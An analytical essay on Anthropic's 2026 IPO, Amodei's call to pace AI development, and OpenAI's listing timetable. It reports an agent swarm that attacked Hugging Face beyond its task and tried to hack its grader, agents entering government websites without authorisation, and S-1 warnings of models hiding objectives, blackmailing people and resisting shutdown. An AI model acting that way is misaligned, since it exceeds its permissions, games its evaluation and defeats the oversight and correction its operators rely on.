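The September reports suggest an ordinary commercial reason for listing. Anthropic's run rate had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, and investors were apparently ready to value the company at twice what they had in May. To raise $100 billion, Anthropic would have had to give new shareholders 9.4% of the company at May's valuation of $965 billion, but only 4.8% at $2 trillion. OpenAI had reportedly hesitated in June because it doubted that investors would meet its price. Anthropic may have gone ahead partly because it expected investors to meet its own price, though it did not give that as a reason.

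With those talks under way, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

### What Amodei argued

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with a dilemma that Amodei and his co-founders had faced since they founded Anthropic. If careful companies refuse to build AI, people lose its benefits or authoritarian governments build it instead, but companies that build it too fast are reckless. Anthropic had tried to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that competitors would feel pressure to match its safety practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

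He had earlier dismissed the idea of slowing AI substantially because he expected authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democratic world agreed to stop. Two developments had changed his mind by September, when he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

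The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but he argued that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could cause a catastrophe. He said he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also said the problem was not OpenAI's alone, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

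A company can spend more on safety every month and still fall behind if its models improve faster than its researchers learn to control them. Amodei therefore concluded that developers had to give safety work time to catch up, as well as invest in it.

He argues that a delay would be useful now, although it would have achieved little in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger systems. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

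This is plausible, but if researchers learn more from stronger models, they will always have some reason to build the next one before slowing down. To answer this, Amodei has to argue that today's models already give researchers more material than they can use, and he does call them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

The "pacing" Amodei proposed was also more limited than the word may suggest. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. A company following this plan would still need money to train expensive models.

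### What Anthropic promised and what it requested

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to one of them. It would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators, from groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) says the evaluators would get a desk, an access badge and a laptop.

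Amodei's other two steps were requests. One was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The other request was for the United States and other democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

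The evaluators are important, despite their modest place in the plan. No company will slow down for long if it suspects its rivals of cheating, so somebody has to be able to look inside each laboratory before any agreement can work. Amodei called this the key step for verification, and he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. But he described their job as checking and reporting, so a company could admit evaluators, answer all their questions and still build its next model as fast as before.

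So accepting the evaluators, the one thing Anthropic promised to do alone, would not by itself slow the company down. Anthropic took the same position in its S-1, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the AI industry in detail. He concluded that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but do the rest only if the whole industry did.

OpenAI had gone a little further in one respect by pausing training for two weeks without waiting for an agreement. The pause was short, and OpenAI's recent accident had made it necessary, but Anthropic's September plan did not promise any unilateral delay.

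### Why a worried company would want to lead

Amodei (2026) explained the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy more fully in a second essay that autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so it is not a fixed probability. A company that makes better choices can therefore reduce the risk from its own models, and from other companies' models if those companies copy it.

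He gives recruitment as an example of how copying works. Many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and he says those companies become much more interested in it once a few recruits have done so. He sometimes sees similar pressure from customers and the media.

This pressure is stronger when it comes from a leading company, because rivals lose more staff and customers to it. Amodei admits that a company that is not in front can still exert some of it. The claim that Anthropic must lead therefore depends on how much influence it would lose by dropping back. A developer in third place with excellent safety research might still persuade others to adopt its methods, particularly if they cost little.

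The argument against one company pausing alone is that its competitors would keep developing AI in the meantime. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September he had written that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down by itself would lose some of that advantage.

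Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous level of capability in 10 months and its nearest rival in 12. If Anthropic alone stops for six months, it gets there in 16 months, but the rival still gets there in 12. The world gains two months but then depends on the rival's safety practices. If both companies stop for six months, the world gains six months. On these figures, a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival can refuse to stop alone and sincerely ask everyone to stop without contradicting itself.

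The example relies on two assumptions that favour Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic is more careful, which outsiders are only beginning to be able to check. The second is that the rival ignores what Anthropic does. If a pause by a leading developer made it easier for others to slow down, or for a government to act, the world would gain more than two months. Altman was publicly calling for slower progress that same weekend, so this was not a remote possibility.

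The link between this position and a share sale is the need for capital, though in September outsiders had to infer it. Frontier models need vast computing capacity, and Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of compute commitments in the 11 months to August, according to a report by The Information that Randall cites. Anthropic must find that money if it wants to stay at the frontier. But it had raised $65 billion from private investors in May, so needing capital does not necessarily mean needing public shareholders. Anthropic's June notice gave no reason for wanting to list, and the quiet period discouraged the company from offering one in September.

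Anthropic's later documents are clearer about why it builds AI. In its S-1, the company told investors that it strives to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported. Its IPO website displayed a passage from the founders' letter saying that AI, "if managed well", could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. These are reasons for Anthropic to exist and succeed, but they would apply equally if it had stayed private.

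The argument in Amodei's September essay also cannot explain why he decided to list Anthropic. The company submitted its draft S-1 by 1 June, more than three months before he called for pacing, and the acceleration that worried him began only around the summer. At most, the argument explains why he saw no need to cancel the listing.

### The charge of contradiction

Critics could draw most of their case from statements by Anthropic's own people. Amodei's essay expressed the fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to seize the entire internet. That period ends in September 2027, before IPO investors would have held their shares for a year. A few days before the essay, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said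 the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Anthropic had just signed contracts for half a trillion dollars of computing capacity and was considering raising up to $100 billion more. AI companies use this capacity largely to train stronger models and sell access to them. Anyone who believes models are improving too fast to control should hesitate to finance the next ones on this scale. In the critics' view, either Amodei did not fully believe his warning, or he believed it and was increasing the danger anyway.

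The conditions he attached strengthen the charge. A request for everyone to slow down commits Anthropic to nothing until its rivals and several governments agree, which may never happen, while the company gains a reputation for responsibility at once. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted in June that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, made a related point to CNBC, though not as an attack. He doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies were not offering to cancel their IPOs, stop increasing their use of computing or stop training models.

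Anthropic had paired a share sale with a call for restraint once before. On 4 June, three days after it announced its confidential filing, its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a paper, "When AI Builds Itself". The paper reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and that a typical engineer shipped about eight times as much per day as in 2024. It recommended that the world keep open the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Bloomberg, a slowdown or pause would require developers around the world to agree and somebody to enforce the agreement.

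*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the June episode, points out that Anthropic published the June paper knowing about the filing, but rejects the charge of hypocrisy. The paper is also evidence against the suspicion that Amodei wrote his September essay only to calm the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, because Anthropic had already been asking for a conditional slowdown for three months. Both appeals could still have been marketing, since they came while the company was preparing to sell shares.

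The charge that Anthropic contradicted itself is weaker than it looks. Amodei asked for a collective slowdown, said he did not want training to stop, and never claimed Anthropic would voluntarily fall behind. A government can sincerely propose disarmament talks while it buys weapons, although its neighbours may reasonably ask whether the purchases help.

The charge that Anthropic was adding to the danger is harder to answer. In the earlier example, suppose that IPO money lets Anthropic reach the dangerous level in eight months instead of 10. The world then loses two months, and more if the rival raises money to keep up. Amodei conceded in November that there is "a real tension", because a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

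His reply is that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy as a whole. He wrote that the company had made many mistakes, but had also given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times to serve its mission. He added that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This answers critics who think Anthropic never gives anything up for its principles, but it leaves open whether the influence that $100 billion would buy outweighs the acceleration it would cause. Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate comparing the two.

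Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The September essay could not show much by that standard, because the only step Anthropic took alone cost it little. The November essay went somewhat further. In it, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

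### How the S-1 described the danger

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the prospectus would test how much the company meant what it said. An essay on a personal website carries far less legal risk than an S-1.

Mowshowitz found the result disappointing. In his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He accused it of playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

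The text of the filing supports only part of this. Anthropic did warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It admitted that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also doubted whether the entire insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a summary from *The Register*, a technology news site, that also includes blackmail of humans and resistance to being shut down among the risks.

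Few companies have given prospective shareholders such an alarming warning. Mowshowitz found its wording too mild, but Reece (2026), a blogger who puts the risk to humanity at 0%, responded to an early Reuters report of it with "Yawn" and complained of extreme rhetoric.

He has a better case on tone and emphasis. Anthropic described existential risk as a concern that people hold, including some "within our organization", which is weaker than saying that its chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The warnings also tend to end with harm to the business. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic explains that a flaw in one model could spread to later ones and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic then says that, as a result, its ability to deploy advanced and useful models "could be adversely affected".

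This is partly because the risk section of a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money, so lawyers describe every danger in terms of lost sales, lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. The frightening passages are also weaker evidence of conviction because they serve a legal purpose. Warning of a danger gives a company more protection if it happens, and leaving out a risk its chief executive had just written an essay about would invite a lawsuit. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted the sentence about existential risk whatever its managers believed.

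The marketing material, where Anthropic had more freedom over what to emphasise, fits Mowshowitz's description better. The excerpt from the founders' letter at the top of the IPO website is about benefits and alludes to danger only in the words "if managed well". Of the roadshow video's 11 chapters, three feature customers and one covers both safety and frontier research.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Mowshowitz. On the cover of its S-1, it came close to answering whether it is willing to pay for safety by reminding investors of its duties as a public benefit corporation. The reminder warns shareholders that they will not always come first, but it does not specify what Anthropic would give up, or when.

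### "Closing the loop"

In his most serious finding, Mowshowitz interprets the business plan in the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's central aim is "closing the loop" and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He equates closing the loop with recursive self-improvement. Six weeks before the public filing, Amodei had named recursive self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down.

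The risk warnings confirm that Anthropic already relied on AI to build AI. It told investors that its models wrote "a large and growing share of our code" and were doing more and more of its research, including work on safety. It added that misaligned models could undermine that work or slip weaknesses into the training of their successors. These passages alone do not establish that full automation was the core of the plan, which remains Mowshowitz's interpretation.

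Anthropic also warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own rate of development "until after it has occurred", according to Carpenter. One of the laws Amodei proposed in November was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that cannot promptly tell how fast its development is going would struggle to obey such a limit, even if it wanted to. This is a strong argument for using Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could watch for the change from inside, rather than leaving the matter to the company.

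Anthropic could reconcile the plan with the proposed law. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would still allow models to do much of the work while people check the results. A limit that bound every developer would also remove the reason Anthropic gave investors for needing to reach recursive self-improvement, since no rival could overtake it by going faster. But this defence depends on a law that did not exist when Anthropic sold its shares. Until one passed, the company was telling investors that it had to pursue a process that it publicly said nobody should pursue unchecked.

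### The statement of 18 November

On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, a group of academics, technologists and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of racing to build the recursively self-improving AI that the company warned about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It also accused the company of quietly watering down its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that would benefit itself. The statement concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

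The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Lee Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award. Some, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, had ties to other AI companies. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the San Francisco non-profit had also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes the signature of Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to accelerate AI. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, signed too. People who disagree this deeply about how dangerous AI is can agree that a company is misdescribing itself, but their joint signature is little evidence of what Anthropic ought to have done.

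Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, and the quiet period gave it a reason not to. Amodei's two essays do address some of the charges.

On racing, he makes the same argument he makes about leadership in general, that a careful company at the front improves the whole industry and that only a coordinated slowdown would help. On branding, he nearly concedes the facts. He openly uses Anthropic's safety practices to win recruits and wants competitors to know it, because he believes this is how good practices spread. Whether that is manipulation or healthy competition depends on whether the practices are real, which is for the evaluators to determine.

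In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He did not accept them. The laws he outlined in November would bind Anthropic too, although a rich company can usually afford audits and assessments more easily than a small one.

The signatories' statement gave no examples of weakened pledges. Amodei came closest to responding when he admitted that Anthropic had navigated the tension "imperfectly", but he did not say then which promises the company had changed or why.

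## Which explanation fits OpenAI's conduct

The summer's safety fears came too late to explain why OpenAI chose 2027 for its listing. But they could explain why Altman ruled out a 2026 listing on 11 September, after Friar, the finance chief, had left that option open on 19 August.

Altman was giving up a small option. Anthropic took 24 days to go from its public S-1 to its first trade. At that pace, OpenAI would have had to file publicly by 24 November to be trading by 18 December, a week before Christmas, so the option had about ten weeks left.

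On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Friar spoke the day after OpenAI's post, so she evidently did not think the break-in and the slowdown that followed had ruled out a 2026 listing.

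If safety did rule out a listing, something must have changed in the next 23 days. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Coxon's resignation alarmed the public. But OpenAI's commercial position changed at about the same time. By 15 September, large investors had approached the company about a private round at $1.2 trillion. The timing therefore fits both explanations.

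### When either reason would be enough

Altman may have sincerely believed that safety justified a delay that Friar would have wanted anyway for other reasons. Either motive could have been enough to make OpenAI wait, and Altman would not have been lying if he mentioned only safety. To learn which motive mattered, one has to ask what OpenAI would have done without the other.

Friar had said a 2026 listing would depend on growth. OpenAI's run rate was up 35% for the quarter when she spoke and more than 70% by the end of September, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI seems to have met her condition and still did not list, so slow growth is a poor explanation for its September decision. Safety could still explain it, but so could the offer of private money and the company's losses.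 OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion from operations that quarter, including the cost of paying staff in shares, while Anthropic lost roughly $567 million.

By late November, slowing growth had become a reason to wait. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion in July, so a rise of 70% would have taken it to at least $42 billion by the end of September. It was $50 billion at the end of November, which means that growth had slowed from about 19% a month to 9% or less. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the $50 billion run rate was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. AI stocks had also fallen sharply at the end of October. Even if Altman had kept open the option of listing in 2026, OpenAI would probably have dropped it for commercial reasons.

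### What to look for in OpenAI's later conduct

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what OpenAI would do after September.

| OpenAI's conduct | If safety was decisive | If price and readiness were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for a listing | Names a safety test and ties the listing to it | Talks about revenue, growth and preparation |
| Model releases | Holds back models that fail its tests, even when it needs sales | Releases quickly, above all before raising money |
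| Training | Pauses until new safeguards are ready | Pauses briefly after an incident, then catches up |
| Private fundraising | Raises enough to do without the stock market | Raises enough to wait for a better price |
| A better market | Leaves the date alone | Brings the date forward |

Evidence about training and releases can show whether OpenAI takes safety seriously, but a company that does could still time its IPO by price. Private fundraising is nearly useless as a test, since a company would want the money whether it was delaying its IPO over safety or price. The conditions OpenAI sets for a listing and its response to a better market are better evidence.

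### Training pauses and delayed models

OpenAI showed restraint in the weeks after the interview. In the week of 21 September it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and gave no date. An open-ended pause like this is the best argument for staying private.

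On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

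The delay came while OpenAI was seeking private money at a valuation well above $1 trillion. Dina notes that OpenAI justified that price partly by pointing to its latest models and to demand for Codex, its coding tool. A company that cared only about its valuation would have been reluctant to tell investors that its next model was not safe enough to sell. These decisions are the best evidence that the concern Altman expressed to *Fortune* was genuine.

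They are weaker evidence that it determined the date of the IPO. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, because another break-in could have driven away the business customers it was trying to win. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when technology companies were under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. And OpenAI had slowed down in August without ruling out a 2026 listing. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered that slowdown the day after Friar's staff meeting.

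OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, fits either explanation. OpenAI's news page *Safety* lists the model on 5 November and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, four days later. Eleven weeks earlier, the company had slowed down partly because a model might be too good at hacking. It may have solved enough of that problem to sell the ability safely, and defenders do need such tools. But OpenAI was also counting on cybersecurity as a business. In December a spokesperson listed it among the company's new commercial opportunities, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the IPO preparations.

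On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors the models its staff use, and protects against misuse after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded from the July incident that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that it now monitored every internal use in which a model had access to tools. These changes are concrete, and the monitoring costs money, but none of them required OpenAI to remain private.

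### The staff warnings of November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, which were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some researchers thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

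An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This fits Altman's September argument, but it describes only a possible delay. Until OpenAI holds back a finished model under the new requirements, outsiders cannot tell how much those requirements constrain it. The reported reply also concerned releases, while some of the employees were worried about training. OpenAI's much stronger internal models suggest that its caution had slowed its releases more than its development of new models.

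People with direct knowledge of the possible effects of a release also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety. That fits the commercial explanation of the delay, but the fear extended to both companies, even though Anthropic had been listed for five days and OpenAI was still private. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar promise, saying the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The report is therefore informative about the danger, but it does little to explain why Anthropic had sold shares and OpenAI had not.

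### The agreement Altman had hinted at

Altman told Shontell in September that he expected some form of cooperation among AI companies, and *Fortune* reported that a pact might be close. Ten weeks later OpenAI was still asking for common limits. In a post, Altman, Brockman and the company proposed restricting how far future AI systems could exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, notes that OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people could monitor a model, but did not specify the threshold or how to pass.

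According to Mills, Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". If the leading developers had already agreed on such limits, OpenAI would have had little need to propose them, so they had probably not made the pact in that form. OpenAI also argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause in training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position.

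The proposal could have supplied the safety condition missing from Altman's interview. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI could have promised to stay private until developers agreed on the first threshold, or until its own models passed the first check. It appears to have applied the idea only to model development. By 1 December it was planning to list in the first half of 2027, and the threshold was still undefined.

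### Brockman's timetable and the private round

On 4 November Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference in Napa, California, that he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027. He said yes when asked whether it could go public that year. He also said that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from business customers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) adds that business revenue had passed consumer revenue ahead of schedule, after strong growth in the third quarter.

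In September Altman had given two conditions for a listing: the readiness of the business and what "the moment is like in society". The published accounts of Brockman's appearance deal only with the first. This is what one would expect if ordinary preparation determined the date, but it is only modest evidence, because the accounts are short and speakers at a business conference are likely to be asked about revenue.

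The private round was meanwhile going badly. Kitson reports that OpenAI had hoped to finish it before Anthropic listed, and wanted the money partly as protection in case its 2027 listing slipped. Investors had until 30 October to commit, and some reduced their allocations. OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with about $11 billion secured, according to HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). A month later, the reported amount secured was still about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors and that none of the adviser's wealthy clients was interested.

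Faisal links the investors' caution to Anthropic's debut, which valued Anthropic below the $2 trillion once expected. The debut may explain why the round stalled in November, but OpenAI had cut its target almost three weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved.

On 1 December EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was moving its expected IPO into the first half of 2027. This was a delay from the original plan for 2026, as headlines said, but it also narrowed OpenAI's plans, because Friar and Brockman had said only "2027". Private money had become harder to find, and staff were more worried about safety than in September. If OpenAI were choosing the date on safety grounds, it should have responded to those worries by pushing the date back or at least making it vaguer. A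 company that needed cash would plan to list sooner. The report is the clearest sign since September that OpenAI was basing its timetable on money, though a plan is easy to change and OpenAI has not announced a date.

### Revenue as the "north star"

On 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as OpenAI's most important metric, its "north star". The term means expected future revenue, discounted more the longer the company must wait for it. He said projects should aim to pay off in about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI". Constantin (2026) relayed the memo from Bloomberg in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* and noted that it went out the day the *Journal* reported the revenue shortfall.

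A metric like this assigns a financial cost to delay. OpenAI's discount rate is not public, but if it were 20% a year, postponing a model by six months would cut the present value of that model's revenue by about 9%, even if every customer waited. Managers could still postpone it for safety reasons, but they would see the cost in the company's main measure of success.

Altman said in September that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could act against its business interests. Less than three months later, Brockman was asking employees to weigh the effect on revenue before starting a project, because "we're going to become a public company". OpenAI was preparing for stock market pressure well before it had any public shareholders.

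The memo does not contradict Altman outright. Brockman told staff to welcome market pressure that made the company more disciplined, but to resist any pressures that "get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He also promised to keep funding long-term work such as drug development. Even a company that had waited for safety reasons would pay more attention to revenue as it prepared to list. But Brockman wrote as though the listing were settled, and the published passages attach no safety condition to it. He described keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier as its most sustained investment and expected them to be the main source of revenue over the next two years, which leaves little room for a long pause.

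The record best fits a mix of safety and commercial motives. Safety concerns changed how OpenAI trained and released models that autumn, and may well have led Altman in September to abandon a 2026 listing. Commercial considerations produced the 2027 date, would probably have prevented a listing in late 2026 anyway, and appear to have guided the plan since.

### Evidence that would decide

Records of what OpenAI's directors discussed between 19 August and 11 September would be the most direct evidence. If they showed that Friar or the banks recommended keeping a 2026 listing possible and the board refused because of safety, Altman's explanation would be largely right. If they showed that the board had already dropped a 2026 listing because of losses or the prospect of private money, safety would be at most an additional reason.

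OpenAI's filings may help sooner, because its confidential drafts will become public with its S-1. The dates on the drafts will show whether its lawyers stopped work before Altman's interview, immediately after it or not at all. The drafts will also show how OpenAI described its safety problems to the SEC over the summer, although they are unlikely to explain why it chose a particular date.

OpenAI could also state its safety conditions before it lists. They would have to be specific enough for outsiders to check, such as a threshold for monitoring its models and an independent judgement that the models had passed. If OpenAI then turned down a good price because it had not met its conditions, that would be strong evidence for the safety explanation. If it listed at a good price without meeting them, or without ever stating any, that would support the commercial explanation.

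If OpenAI delayed again in a weak market, that would not show which explanation is correct, because it would again have two reasons to wait, each sufficient on its own. Such a delay could realistically happen in 2027, since investors are already resisting a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

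## Whether either company needed public money

The two companies' accounts mostly contradict the simplest financial explanation, that Anthropic listed because it needed cash and OpenAI waited because it did not. Anthropic's S-1 showed reserves of more than $100 billion and operations that had started to generate cash, while OpenAI's operations were losing more than $4 billion a month. Anthropic would still need a lot of money later, because it had signed contracts for computing capacity that run as far as 2045.

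### What the figures were and when they became public

In September, outsiders mostly had to compare the two companies using leaked figures. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported OpenAI's second-quarter results in August, and CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) summarised them in Chinese. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss, which included the cost of paying staff in shares, grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled over the same period to about $11.6 billion, and it made a small operating profit. Zhang Beibei's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, put OpenAI's irrevocable compute commitments at about $665 billion up to 2030.

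Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May, but the company's full accounts came out only in the autumn, in stages. The S-1 of 26 October covered the first half of the year, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments from it. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examined that quarter in detail. A further amendment on 10 November put the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

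All of OpenAI's figures in the table come from press reports, because the company has not published accounts.

| Measure | Company | Known by mid-September 2026 | Disclosed or reported later | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | Anthropic | About $11.6 billion, April–June | $11.56 billion, April–June; $16.96 billion, July–September | CBINEWS; Rijo |
| | OpenAI | $6.7 billion, April–June | Not published | CBINEWS |
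| Run rate | Anthropic | $47 billion in May; more than $65 billion at the end of July | $68 billion, multiplying third-quarter revenue by four | Fortune and other press reports; Rijo |
| | OpenAI | About $25 billion in July | $50 billion at the end of November | Rolfes; *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Operating result | Anthropic | Small profit, April–June | Profit of $974 million, April–June; loss of $567 million, July–September | CBINEWS; Rijo |
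| | OpenAI | Loss of $12.3 billion, April–June | Loss of about $13.5 billion, July–September | CBINEWS; Faisal |
| Cash | Anthropic | Not published | $122 billion with short-term investments, S-1 of 26 October | Tully |
| | OpenAI | Not published | Not published | |
| Money raised | Anthropic | $65 billion in May | About $141 billion in total before the IPO | Tully; Mowshowitz |
| | OpenAI | More than $180 billion in total, including $122 billion in March | About $11 billion secured in a new private round | Garfinkle; HedgeCo |
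| Compute commitments | Anthropic | About $517 billion, signed in the 11 months to August | $900.9 billion, up to 2045 | Randall; EconoTimes |
| | OpenAI | About $665 billion, up to 2030 | Not published | Zhang |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations cost about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, and OpenAI's cost about $2.74. The comparison is rough because the companies count some of their sales differently, but accounting choices are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

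### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was almost five times its revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes. The operating loss was only $693 million, and other non-operating items account for the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

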